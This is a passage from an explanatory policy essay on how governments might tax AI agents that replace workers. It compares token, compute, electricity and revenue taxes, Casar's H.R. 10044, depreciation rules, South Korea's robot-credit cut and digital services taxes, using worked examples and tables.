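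Abbott and Bogenschneider's corporate self-employment tax would cover new firms and firms that use attrition or hiring freezes, because it doesn't require anyone to have left. The Treasury would compare a firm's profits with its payroll and tax the firm if the ratio were too high for its industry. Abbott and Bogenschneider use profits rather than sales, which the technology writer William Meisel had suggested, because a sales-based tax would fall hardest on discount retailers, which sell a great deal and earn little on each sale.

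They don't give a formula for the bill, but they want it to match the wage taxes that the firm avoided. Suppose accounting companies normally make 50 cents of profit for each dollar of payroll. The company with three employees and forty agents makes $400,000 in profit and pays $200,000 in wages. At the normal ratio, its payroll would be $800,000, which is $600,000 more than it pays. Wage taxes of 15.3% on that difference would be $91,800.

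A firm's payroll may be low relative to its earnings for reasons unrelated to agents. A firm with a valuable patent or a famous brand also earns a lot per dollar of payroll. A firm that sends its bookkeeping to an outside company with human clerks would look automated too, and it would pay tax for workers when the outside company had already paid tax on them. A firm that made no profit would owe nothing, however many people it had replaced.

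The normal ratio would also rise as agents spread. If every accounting company switched to agents and kept part of the savings, the average ratio might rise from 0.5 to 2, and the company with forty agents would be typical and owe nothing. The Treasury could freeze the ratio at its level before agents arrived, but within a few years it would be taxing companies for differing from how the industry used to work.

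## Taxes on tokens, computing power and AI revenue

Comparing a firm with its industry stops working once the whole industry runs on agents. But the vendors of those agents still bill their customers, and many measure each customer's use to do so. Casar (2026) based his proposal in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* on this, a few months before he introduced his bill. AI companies already count tokens to know what to charge their largest customers, he argued, so the government could base a tax on the same count.

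Another advantage of a tax on sales is that loss-making vendors such as OpenAI and Anthropic would owe it from their first sale. Casar notes that his tax would therefore work even if employers fired people before AI companies became profitable.

Amodei suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to Osmonbekov, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on the tokens it uses. The investor Mark Cuban proposed taxing commercial AI providers at less than 50 cents per million tokens (Shark Tank Blog, *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*).

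All of these taxes apply in the same way whether AI assists a worker or replaces one. A 3% tax on a $25,000 subscription raises $750 whether an accounts clerk uses the agent to process more invoices or the firm dismisses the clerk and lets the agent do the work.

Casar answers, in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, that AI use would grow as unemployment grows, so the tax would raise more when the country needed more. Even if that is true of the country, it might not be true of the firms that pay the tax. In the study by Kharazian and colleagues, the firms that spent the most on AI, which would have paid most of the tax, added jobs. The Tax Foundation compares targeted AI taxes to a tax on inventory software in the 1980s and 1990s. The comparison is good because the number of inventory clerks grew as computers took over part of their job.

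At these rates, the taxes would also raise little compared with payroll taxes. Replacing a tenth of federal payroll tax revenue with a 3% tax on AI sales would require about $6 trillion in sales a year, more than the federal government's entire annual revenue.

### A fixed sum per token or a share of the price

Cuban's levy is a fixed amount per token, while Amodei's tax is a percentage of the price (ad valorem). The difference matters because AI models vary widely in how many tokens they use for the same task, such as matching an invoice to an order, and in what each token costs.

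| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Price per million tokens | $2.00 | $0.20 |
| Price of the task | 2 cents | 2 cents |
| Levy of 50 cents per million tokens | 0.5 cents, or 25% of the price | 5 cents, or 250% of the price |
| Ad valorem tax of 2% | 0.04 cents | 0.04 cents |

The levy would push the firm toward model A without benefiting the clerk, since both models do the same work. It would also favor companies that sell expensive models using few tokens.

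A fixed levy also becomes a larger percentage of the price as models get cheaper. If both models became 90% cheaper, the same 50 cents per million tokens would add 250% to the price of model A and 2,500% to the price of model B. Congress would have to keep cutting the levy to stop it from closing the market. The 2% tax would stay at 2%, but it would raise a tenth as much money from the same amount of work by agents.

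Steyer's version shows how easily a legislator could get the units wrong. He wanted to charge "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data", as Bloomberg Government reported, but didn't specify the fraction. If the unit is a token, even a hundredth of a cent comes to $100 per million tokens, fifty times the price of model A.

Holtz-Eakin raised a more basic objection, that a tax with no identifiable base is in trouble. He asked how anyone could identify one token in a digital world where things can be "multiplied, divided, rearranged" without limit. He is right about a fixed levy. Each model has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and a company could halve its tax by changing its tokenizer so that each token covered twice as much text. The count also depends on the language, so a firm might owe more than another that sends its suppliers the same letters in a different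 language.

The objection is much weaker against an ad valorem tax, which is a percentage of the price. A vendor that doubled the size of its tokens would have to double the price of each one to earn the same revenue, and the tax would not change. The tax office would need to know only what the customer paid, as it does for a sales tax.

### Computing power and electricity

Another option is to tax the computing behind the tokens, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic on a chip. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) argue for token taxes in *Position*. They concede that FLOPs may be easier to audit but think they track displaced work less well. In their example, a model writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. If its maker halves the computing the model needs, a FLOP tax falls by half, while the number of tokens and the value of the displaced work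 stay the same.

This argument supports a fixed levy per token better than their own proposal, a tax set as a percentage of the price. If competition forced the maker to pass on its savings, the price would fall and so would their tax. Models A and B are also a problem for the argument, because they do identical work but one uses ten times as many tokens as the other.

A tax on the computing power used to train models would be even less connected to any worker, because training happens before customers use the model and the tax would be the same however many workers the model later replaced. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* adds that this tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. It also points out a conflict in all such proposals between slowing AI and raising money, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

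Electricity is the easiest of these bases to measure, since utilities already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced a bill in August 2026 to charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centers with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. Even if the accounts agent used 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, the tax on its electricity would be $10.

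Much of that electricity runs email, video and online banking, and it is hard to separate out the part used for AI. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a search engine that uses electricity to answer a query, which produces data that later helps to train an AI model. It isn't obvious, even in principle, whether that electricity is AI-related.

In an August white paper, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon proposed an excise tax on the gross receipts, meaning all revenue before costs, of companies that operate data centers in the United States. In October he followed it with bills that pair a data center tax with help for displaced workers (Bramwell, 2026, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers*). The tax is linked to displacement through how the government would spend the money.

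### Who would collect a token tax

Irwin and colleagues have the most detailed plan for collecting a token tax. They would add a percentage to the vendor's token bill, so a 10% tax on $1,000 of tokens would raise $100. The cloud company that runs the model would calculate and report the tax. Where one company both builds the model and owns the computers it runs on, as Google does, that company would have to calculate and report the tax itself, so there would be no independent check.

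Business purchases would be exempt, so the tax would not apply to the accounts agent. (Steyer instead wanted to tax large-scale corporate use and leave consumers alone.) A tax on businesses could still use the same collection method.

The cloud company would try up to three kinds of audit, in order.

1. In a black-box audit, it compares the vendor's reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
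2. If that fails, it charges a norm rate based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses per run. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway's taxation of oil companies.
3. If the norm rate fails too, the vendor must open the process that generates the tokens to outside auditors. They call this a white-box audit and want it only as a last resort, because it exposes trade secrets.

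The first audit is difficult because a vendor can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, substitute a cheaper model for the one it sold, or generate hidden reasoning tokens that the auditor never sees. The second suits short chats better than agents. If the norm is 2,000 tokens and an agent uses 2 million to reconcile a year of bank statements, a vendor that managed to be taxed on the norm would pay a thousandth of the correct tax.

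Irwin and colleagues want researchers to develop watermarks that reveal how many tokens a text contains, and secure areas on chips that can prove which program ran. They acknowledge that neither method works yet and that the government would need white-box audits for now.

Comparing a vendor's tax filings with its customers' invoices may be a simpler check. A dishonest vendor wants to show its customer a high token count and the tax office a low one, and a business customer keeps the invoice because it deducts the cost. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, this comparison would catch ordinary cheating without counting tokens. The audits matter more where no bill shows the value of the tokens, as with flat-rate subscriptions, free use, and models a company runs for itself.

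Self-hosting is the largest gap in the plan. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself buys no tokens, and no cloud company acts as an intermediary between it and the government. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. They say the government would also need a way to verify which companies "use AI labour", because a firm on the register might be using its chips to design bridges. A tax on tokens was supposed to avoid the need for this distinction.

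### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, has a rule for open-weight models. Casar introduced the bill on August 6, 2026 with Representatives Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

The tax would fall on companies that develop a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular tasks) or sell access to one. PRIA, a service that tracks legislation, says in its summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, that the tax would also cover companies that modify such models and that the bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. An ordinary firm that subscribes to an agent would owe nothing directly and would pay only if the vendor raised its price.

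Each company would pay the larger of 2% of the fair market value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services, including certain transactions with related companies. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and both increase when unemployment is higher. The table applies the 2% and 3% rates to three imaginary vendors.

| Vendor | Market value of tokens | AI revenue | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax owed |
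|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells every token at the market price | $100 million | $100 million | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Sells flat-rate subscriptions to heavy users | $300 million | $100 million | $6 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| Uses its model only for its own work | $100 million | none | $2 million | none | $2 million, or nothing |

For a vendor that charges market prices, the tax is 3% of revenue, although its official title describes a tax on "artificial intelligence token usage". The amount based on tokens is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times what the vendor earns from them.

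Casar says he chose the higher of the two to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. Taxing the market value of tokens already prevents most of that, for the same reason that weakens Holtz-Eakin's objection. The higher-of-the-two rule is more useful against a vendor that sells tokens below the market price or gives them away. It requires knowing the market price, which is easy to find for a model with a public price list but hard to determine for one that a company has never sold.

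The third vendor's tax depends on how the proposal is worded. In Representative Casar's own summary, the tax is on the tokens that companies sell, but in PRIA's it is on the tokens they process. The difference could be large for a company such as Anthropic, because the work of its own agents would not be taxed under the first wording.

The unemployment measure is U-4, which counts the unemployed plus people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none. It would rise in a recession that had nothing to do with AI, and it would not count graduates who go back to university.

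### Three firms that run their own model

In Casar's summary, the company that deploys an open-weight model owes the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". This is the only part of the tax that depends on what happens to workers. Vendors of hosted models would owe the tax regardless of how their customers used the models.

Imagine three firms that each have ten clerks earning $60,000 and match 1,000 invoices a day. All three install the same open-weight model on their own computers.

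- The first firm lays off five clerks and matches as many invoices as before.
- The second used to add two clerks a year to keep up with growing business. It stops hiring, keeps its ten clerks, and matches 1,200 invoices a day.
- The third wins new customers, hires two more clerks, and matches 2,000 invoices a day.

The words "reduce workforce costs" leave open what to compare the costs with, and there are at least three possibilities.

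| Test | First firm (layoffs) | Second firm (no hiring) | Third firm (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll compared with last year | Down 50%: taxed | Unchanged: not taxed | Up 20%: not taxed |
| Payroll per invoice | Down 50%: taxed | Down 17%: taxed | Down 40%: taxed |
| Payroll compared with what it would have been without the model | Lower, unless the firm was shrinking anyway: taxed | Lower, if it would have gone on hiring: taxed | Unknown |

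The payroll comparison is the only one a tax office could make from existing returns, but it misses the firm that stopped hiring. Payroll per invoice catches that firm but makes the third firm look worse, even though the third firm is the only one that created jobs. The last test comes closest to what the sponsors probably want, but nobody can know how much the third firm would have grown without the model.

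The clause could also depend on purpose, since it covers a model that a company uses "to reduce" costs. The third firm might then owe the tax because a manager once wrote in an email that the model would save on hiring, while the first would owe nothing if it had documented that its aim was to reduce errors.

The tax would be too small to justify an investigation. If each invoice takes 100,000 tokens worth 2 cents, as with model B, the first firm uses $20 of tokens a day, or $5,000 over 250 working days. It sells no AI services, so its tax would be 2% of that amount, or $100 a year. The payroll tax on the five clerks it dismissed was $45,900. A much higher rate would justify an investigation, but it would also give firms a reason to contest the wording in court.

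### Software that nobody calls AI

All of these taxes need a definition of AI, or at least of an AI product. Faivre and Cen warn that it is hard to define "AI-ness" and to choose which company in the supply chain should pay. If the definition is technical, companies can design their products to fall outside it.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. Its definition of AI services covers models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which the commerce secretary would adjust every year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. A company could stay under the limit by training several smaller models and sending each request to the most suitable one, or by training a small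 model on a large model's answers. The annual adjustment would help the government keep up, but the limit would still depend on how a company built a model, not on what the model can do in an accounts office.

The bill would also make companies separate their AI business from the rest. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of companies that might count as AI companies among the bill's practical problems. Separation is hardest where a vendor has added an agent to software that customers already buy, as Salesforce increasingly does. For example, an accounting package that includes an agent might cost $1,000 a year, while the software company pays a model vendor $50 for the tokens.

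| What the tax applies to | Tax at 3% |
|---|---|
| The whole package | $30.00 |
| The tokens that the software company buys | $1.50 |
| A separate price of $1 that the software company sets for the agent | $0.03 |

The software company could say that the $1,000 is mostly for the ledger, the payroll forms and the telephone support, and it might be right. H.R. 10044's token test would set a minimum tax. If the software company counted as a seller of access to a foundation model, it would owe at least 2% of the $50, or $1, whatever price it put on the agent. But the model vendor would also owe tax on the same tokens.

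Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxing activities that governments can measure, such as electricity use or sales, because legislators don't first have to agree on what AI is. This works well if the aim is to raise money or pay for a strained power grid, but not if it is to protect jobs.

The tax office could also avoid a technical definition by relying on companies' own marketing. If a vendor advertises its product as an AI agent that does the work of a clerk, the tax office could treat it as one. The vendor would then have to pay the tax or give up the claim, which may be worth a lot while customers and investors are enthusiastic about AI.

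If the tax rate were low, many companies would probably keep the marketing claim and pay. If it were high, they would describe the same product as "smart workflow software" that helps clerks, and the tax would fall mainly on companies that were slow to change their marketing. It would also apply to a company that exaggerates, such as one that sells an ordinary spreadsheet template as an AI accountant.

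### Work that agents do abroad

An AI agent can run on a computer in any country with a good internet connection. The Tax Foundation says the bills to withdraw tax breaks from American data centers might drive AI investment overseas. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on electricity or water to make companies look for places where those taxes are lower.

Irwin and colleagues would avoid this by charging the tax where the customer is. If a vendor bills a user in Greece, Greece collects the tax, even if the computers are in Virginia. They favor this partly because it would bring revenue to countries that have no AI companies. It would also make server location irrelevant for a tax aimed at American jobs, but customers can move too.

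| Arrangement | Tax on American data centers | American tax on tokens billed to American customers |
|---|---|---|
| An American firm uses an agent on American servers | Applies | Applies |
| An American firm uses an agent on Canadian servers | Does not apply | Applies |
| A German firm uses an agent on American servers | Applies | Does not apply |
| An American firm's Irish subsidiary buys an agent on Irish servers to process the American invoices | Does not apply | Does not apply |
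| An American firm pays a bookkeeping company in Manila, which uses agents on local servers | Does not apply | Does not apply |

In the fourth arrangement, tax officials could look at who benefits from the agent's work and treat the parent company as the customer. They already examine dealings between related companies for other taxes. They would have no such power over the bookkeeping company in Manila, which is unrelated to the American firm. The American firm itself might not know whether agents or people did the work, because the accounts and invoice it receives would look the same either way. Congress could tax all bookkeeping that American firms buy from abroad, but that would also tax work done by clerks in Manila.

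## Capital allowances and the definition of a machine

Besides creating new taxes, such as one on tokens or on foreign bookkeeping, governments could change a deduction that firms already claim. A capital allowance, which Americans call depreciation, lets a firm subtract the cost of long-lived assets, such as machines, from its taxable profit, usually over several years. Because different assets get different allowances, judges and tax officials have spent more than a century deciding what counts as a machine. If they could also tell which machines replace workers, legislators could give those machines a smaller allowance.

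### What British courts count as plant

British firms claim allowances on "plant and machinery", and the courts took their definition of plant from *Yarmouth v France* (1887). In that case, a carthorse with a habit of kicking broke its driver's leg. The driver sued his employer under a law that covered defective plant, so the court had to decide whether a horse could be plant. Lord Justice Lindley thought it could, because the word covers "whatever apparatus is used by a business man for carrying on his business". His definition includes anything, alive or not, that the firm keeps for permanent use, but not the goods it sells.

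Later judges distinguished between things that a firm uses in its trade and things that are merely the setting for it.

| Case | Object | Plant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J. Lyons v Attorney-General* (1944) | Lamps in a tea shop | No | They lit the premises |
| *Jarrold v John Good* (1963) | Movable office partitions | Yes | The firm kept rearranging its offices to suit its work |
| *IRC v Barclay, Curle* (1969) | A dry dock | Yes | It raised and lowered ships for repair |
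| *Munby v Furlong* (1977) | A barrister's law books | Yes | He worked with them |
| *Benson v Yard Arm Club* (1979) | A ship converted into a restaurant | No | It was the place where customers ate |
| *IRC v Scottish & Newcastle Breweries* (1982) | Light fittings and murals in hotels | Yes | The hotels sold atmosphere |

Whether something is plant depends on the business as well as the object, which is why light fittings were plant in a hotel but not in a tea shop. An inspector can settle this by visiting the hotel, but a visit would not show whether a machine had replaced a worker. The courts have never needed to know that. The carthorse was plant whether it helped its driver move more goods or let the wharf manage with fewer porters.

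The question no longer arises for software, because Parliament has treated it as plant since 1992. A firm that buys an accounting program gets the same allowance whether the program helps its clerk or replaces them.

### American asset classes and what they are worth

American law relies more on lists. The Internal Revenue Service assigns each kind of asset a number of years over which firms deduct its cost, based on what the asset is and which industry uses it. The period is five years for computers, seven for office furniture and 39 for office buildings. A robot in a car factory falls into the same seven-year class as most of the factory's other machinery.

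For software, the schedule depends on how the firm got it.

| How the firm gets an AI agent | When it deducts the cost |
|---|---|
| Subscribes | As it pays |
| Buys off-the-shelf software | At once (the ordinary schedule is three years) |
| Pays programmers in the United States to build it | At once (five years for costs from 2022 to 2024) |
| Pays programmers abroad to build it | Over 15 years |
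| Gets custom software by buying another company | Over 15 years |

The immediate deductions for purchased and home-built software come from a law Congress passed in July 2025. It permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of a machine in the first year if its tax life is 20 years or less and they acquired it after January 19, 2025. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, notes that research and factory buildings also qualify, but that firms still have to deduct the cost of other commercial buildings over three to four decades.

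A firm deducts the same total under every schedule, so it gains only by getting the tax saving sooner. The table shows the gain on a $100,000 asset, assuming a 21% tax rate and a 7% discount rate (the yearly return the firm could earn on the money elsewhere).

| Schedule | Value today of the tax saved | Loss compared with deducting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Full deduction now | $21,000 | none |
| The ordinary American five-year schedule, starting now | $18,700 | $2,300 |
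| Five equal yearly deductions, starting in a year | $17,200 | $3,800 |
| 39 equal yearly deductions, starting in a year | $7,100 | $13,900 |

The tax difference between a machine and a building is large enough to justify a lawsuit, but the difference between two kinds of machine is much smaller. If Congress made firms use the five-year depreciation schedule for machines that replace workers, a firm that bought a $100,000 machine to replace the $60,000-a-year clerk would lose $2,300 to $3,800 once. The payroll tax on the clerk over the same five years would have been $45,900.

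### Does the tax system favor machines?

The timing of deductions also explains much of the gap between the effective tax rates on labor (25.5%) and on equipment and software (5%) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020). The paper compares what an asset has to earn before tax with what its investors keep.

Suppose a company buys $1,000 of software that loses $246 of its value in a year, and its shareholders want a return of $43.60. (Both figures follow from the paper's averages.) If the company can deduct the whole $1,000 at once, the software has to earn $289.60 to cover both. The government in effect pays 21% of the price and takes 21% of the earnings, so the company's tax on an ordinary return is zero. If slower deductions are worth 90 cents on the dollar, the software has to earn $297.30. Tax then takes $7.70 of the $51.30 profit, an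 effective rate of 15%. A short delay matters this much because the profit on software is small compared with its loss of value.

Shareholders still owe tax on their dividends and capital gains. Borrowing lowers the rate further, since a company can deduct interest. If the company can also deduct the equipment's cost immediately, the effective rate falls below zero when lenders pay tax at a lower rate than the company. Acemoglu and colleagues averaged these cases according to how firms are organized and financed, using the taxes companies actually pay instead of the official rates. They put the effective tax rate on equipment and software at about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. They attribute about half of the decline to more generous depreciation allowances.

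The estimated tax on labor combines the 15.3% payroll tax with an average income tax of about 10%. It also counts 35 cents of every dollar employers spend on benefits as a tax, because studies suggest workers value a dollar of benefits at about 65 cents.

Michel, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects this account. He argues that firms deduct wages in the year they pay them, so letting them deduct a machine in the same way is equal treatment, not a subsidy. He thinks the estimate for capital is low mostly because it doesn't account for timing. He cites average tax rates on investment in the mid-20s to mid-30s, and an average federal rate on labor of 17%. He argues that the only large difference left in a firm's choice is the employer's half of the payroll tax, which workers pay for through lower wages.

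Michel is right that the firm's own deductions favor neither the clerk nor the agent. The two sides otherwise answer different questions. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate the tax on one more machine that earns only an ordinary return, whereas Michel's averages include exceptional profits, which an immediate deduction does not shelter from tax. If AI companies become very profitable, the 5% figure will understate their tax. Michel's payroll tax argument works better for wages that have had years to adjust than for a clerk on a fixed salary or the minimum wage.

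Researchers disagree about whether workers' share of income has fallen. Acemoglu and colleagues report a drop from 63% to 56% in private businesses outside farming between 1980 and 2017. Michel puts labor's share near its long-run average of 69%, but he measures income after taxes and depreciation. Subtracting depreciation matters because more of today's investment goes to software, which loses value quickly.

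American taxes may favor machines, but *Automation and Taxation* (2021) found no evidence that changes in tax systems had driven excessive automation in Europe.

### Taxing some machines more than others

Acemoglu and colleagues would prefer to lower the tax on labor to about 18% and raise the tax on capital to about 27%. If that is impossible, they propose an automation tax of about 10%, so that a firm would automate a task only if doing so cut the task's cost by more than 10%. The clerk costs the firm $64,590, so the tax would stop it from switching to a $60,000 agent, which saves 7%, but not to a $25,000 agent, which saves 61%. The tax is meant to prevent automation that displaces people for little gain. In their model, it is often best to subsidize machines at tasks they do much better than people.

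In a comment published with Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, the economist Lawrence Katz doubted that a tax office could run such a tax. Officials can set different rates for buildings, equipment and software, but some software helps workers and some displaces them. If the rates differed, firms would relabel their assets to get the lower one.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles find that taxing robots can reduce inequality. This is an exception to the usual advice, which is to tax all machines alike so that firms choose the cheapest way to produce. In their model, robots replace workers in routine jobs and make other workers more productive, so cheaper robots widen the pay gap. A government could narrow the gap with a steeper income tax, but that discourages high earners from working. A tax on robots directly raises demand for routine workers.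 Taxing machines that helped both groups equally would not change the gap, so robots would have to be taxed separately.

The tax should also be temporary. Workers in the model choose an occupation when they are young, and those already in routine jobs cannot switch. Once they have retired, the best tax on robots is zero, because younger people have been able to choose other work. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) uses similar reasoning but gives a different argument for ending the tax. He estimates that in the United States, a robot tax brings a small gain that almost disappears as robots get cheaper. He also shows that a subsidy is better than a tax under some conditions.

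These arguments may not apply to AI agents. If agents take over the work of well-paid analysts and lawyers, the pay gap could narrow, and a tax meant to reduce inequality would lose its purpose. A government that followed the advice anyway would need to list the machines it wanted to tax.

### South Korea's list

South Korea had a list of this kind but used it to subsidize machines. Since 2002 it had given firms a tax credit for a percentage of their spending on "productivity increase facilities". In 2017 the new government of Moon Jae-in announced that it would cut the credit for all but small firms, starting in 2018.

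| Firm size | Credit in 2017 | Credit in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

This only reduced a subsidy, as Kovacev points out in *A Taxing Dilemma*, though many newspapers called it the world's first robot tax. The Korea Times (2025) has since reported proposals in South Korea for an actual robot tax and a token tax.

The law did not define a productivity increase facility. A presidential decree referred to equipment for improving production, automation and the use of information, and a finance ministry ordinance listed the equipment. The list included robot controllers, automatic warehouses, computers for designing products, software for managing orders and sales, and spinning machines that ran at 6,000 meters a minute or more. It therefore covered both the workstations engineers use for design and the loaders that replace warehouse workers.

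Kovacev, a tax lawyer, explains why such a list works better for a credit than for a tax. A firm that wants a credit tells the tax office about its new machine and argues that it belongs on the list. A firm facing a tax would keep quiet, so officials would have to discover each new technology themselves.

He thinks a tax could work for a single, easily described machine. In 2017, members of Geneva's cantonal parliament proposed charging shops 10,000 Swiss francs a month for each automated checkout, defined as a payment device that customers can use without help from staff. The proposal never became law. The definition suits a checkout because an inspector can see the device and watch customers use it. If AI agents were defined in a similar way, for example as software that pays an invoice without help from staff, the definition would no longer apply once a clerk had to click "approve".

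### What happened when the credit shrank

In *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, Braun (2026) and four co-authors measured the cut's effect on robot installations by comparing South Korean industries with the same industries in Japan. After 2018, the South Korean industries installed about 30% fewer robots a year than their Japanese counterparts.

To measure the effect on jobs, the study matched South Korean firms that lost part of the credit with similar firms that kept it, and followed both groups from 2014 to 2021. Employment at the affected firms rose by 2% on average, which is too little to distinguish from chance. It rose by about 4% at the larger and older firms, which can raise money more easily. Their total spending on staff did not rise significantly, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. Smaller and younger firms cut their investment and did not hire significantly more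 people.

An earlier version of the study, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported in its summary that affected firms increased employment, without limiting the result to firms with easy access to money. DongIk Kang, Jung Hyuk Lee and Simon Quach found a rise in employment of about 3.8% among firms with revenue of 50 to 200 billion won, along with lower earnings per worker. Both teams found that some firms hired people when robots became more expensive, but neither result shows that a robot tax would create jobs everywhere.

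The other effects are large enough to call for caution. For a medium-sized firm, the cut raised the after-tax cost of a $100,000 machine from about $75,500 to $77,500, or 2.6%, and robot installations fell by 30%. Braun notes that American firms have also reacted strongly to small changes in depreciation. But investment at the affected firms fell by nearly 3% of their assets, though the average firm in the sample invested only 6% of its assets a year and fewer than a quarter of large firms had ever used the credit. The government also cut large firms' credits for research and safety equipment at about the same time, which could explain part of the fall. Installations had already begun to drop in 2017, even though firms that expected a smaller credit had a reason to buy early.

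### An agent that the firm doesn't own

South Korea's credit was a share of what a firm paid for a machine. Depreciation applies to assets a firm owns, and Lindley's definition of plant covered things a business keeps for permanent use. A firm that subscribes to an AI agent owns no such asset and can cancel next month. It deducts the $25,000 as an ordinary expense, like rent, so denying the firm depreciation would have no effect.

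Slower depreciation would still affect the company that owns the servers. Ramzanali lists denying federal tax breaks to data centers as an option, and counts $75 billion in such breaks for Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia in 2025. But very little of the cost would reach the firm that dismissed the clerk. Suppose $10,000 of the subscription pays for servers. If the vendor had to deduct them over five years, it could make up the loss by charging about $300 more a year, and it would charge the same increase to firms whose clerks use the agent.

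To reach the firm, Congress would have to limit the firm's deduction for the subscription. Refusing the deduction entirely would cost a profitable firm $5,250 a year, slightly more than its $4,590 half of the clerk's payroll tax. A firm without profits would lose nothing for now. American law already limits deductions for some ordinary expenses, such as business meals, which are usually only half deductible. But a restaurant bill is easier to recognize than an AI agent, which may come as part of an accounting package.

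Congress has also tied deductions to wages. Kovacev cites a tax break for domestic production, repealed in 2017, that was capped based on a firm's payroll. He likes this approach because officials don't have to define a robot or find out which workers it replaced. A similar rule could let firms deduct AI services only up to 20% of their payroll, although it would still need a definition of AI services. The table applies this cap to three firms, with AI agents priced at $25,000 and at $6,000 a year.

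| Firm | Payroll | Most it can deduct | Extra tax at $25,000 per agent | Extra tax at $6,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced five of its ten clerks with five agents | $300,000 | $60,000 | $13,650 | none |
| Kept all ten clerks and added five agents to grow | $600,000 | $120,000 | $1,050 | none |
| Opened with three employees and forty agents | $200,000 | $40,000 | $201,600 | $42,000 |

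At the higher price, the limit affects the firm that cut jobs far more than the one that kept them, and no one has to prove why the clerks left. It also affects the new company, which would escape a layoff tax. The firm that replaced its clerks is unlikely to keep people on the payroll with nothing to do, as Kovacev warns rules like this can lead firms to do, because it would have to add $325,000 in wages to avoid $13,650 in tax. It could more easily pay an outside bookkeeping company that uses agents and deduct the full fee.

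Cheaper agents weaken the limit. At $6,000 each, five agents cost $30,000, so the limit would affect the firm that replaced its clerks only if it were below 10% of payroll. Below 5%, it would also affect the firm that kept them. Even at 5%, the firm that replaced five clerks would owe $3,150 more a year, far less than the $45,900 in lost payroll tax.

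## Digital services taxes and the definition of a digital activity

A limit on deductions for AI services would need a legal definition of those services, and governments have some experience defining online services for tax purposes. More than a dozen countries have introduced a digital services tax, a tax on large firms' revenue from listed online activities, charged where the users are. These taxes weren't meant for AI agents, but they show how well a government can specify what it taxes by listing activities instead of defining a technology.

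### Users without an office

International tax rules, which are about a century old, generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only to the extent that the company does something physical there, such as running an office or a factory. If a shop in Leeds paid a social network's Irish subsidiary to show advertisements to people in Leeds, Britain could tax the profit of the network's London office, but that might be a small part of what the network earns from British users.

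In October 2021, governments agreed on the outline of a plan to share the right to tax some of the profits of the most profitable multinationals according to where their users are. The British and French taxes were supposed to last only until governments reached a final agreement, which they have not done.

The justification for these taxes was that users create value. A UK government consultation response (2019) referred to the participation of "an active UK user base". The record of a 2019 committee meeting at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes the French tax as resting on users' "free labor". People who post photographs, review hotels or list their apartments make a platform more attractive to everyone else without being paid for it.

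This argument doesn't fit an accounts agent. A firm that subscribes to one is a customer, and the agent would match the firm's invoices just as well if the vendor had no other customers in the country. The case for taxing the agent depends on the firm no longer paying a clerk to do that work.

### How the British and French taxes work

Both taxes apply only to groups of companies that earn a lot from the listed activities, worldwide and in the country itself.

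| | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|
| Listed activities | Social media, search engines, online marketplaces | Connecting users with each other (including marketplaces), placing targeted advertisements, selling user data for advertising |
| Worldwide revenue from them | More than £500 million | More than €750 million |
| Domestic revenue from them | More than £25 million | More than €25 million |
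| Rate | 2% | 3% |
| Tax-free amount | The first £25 million | None |
| Relief for low profit margins | Yes | No |

A group whose marketplace earns £1 billion a year in commission, £225 million of it from British users, passes both British thresholds. It subtracts the tax-free £25 million and owes 2% of the remaining £200 million, or £4 million.

If the group earns little profit on its British business, it can choose to replace the 2% rate with 0.8 times its operating margin. This lowers the tax whenever the margin is below 2.5%. With a margin of 1%, the group would owe £1.6 million, and with a loss it would owe nothing.

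The French tax base is a group's worldwide revenue multiplied by the share of the service that relates to France. A group with €1 billion of revenue and a French share of 22.5% would owe 3% of €225 million, or €6.75 million, whether or not it made a profit.

Because the French tax has no tax-free amount, it also rises abruptly at the threshold. When a group's French revenue grows from €25 million to €25.1 million, its tax jumps from nothing to about €750,000. The same increase in Britain, in pounds, adds £2,000 in tax.

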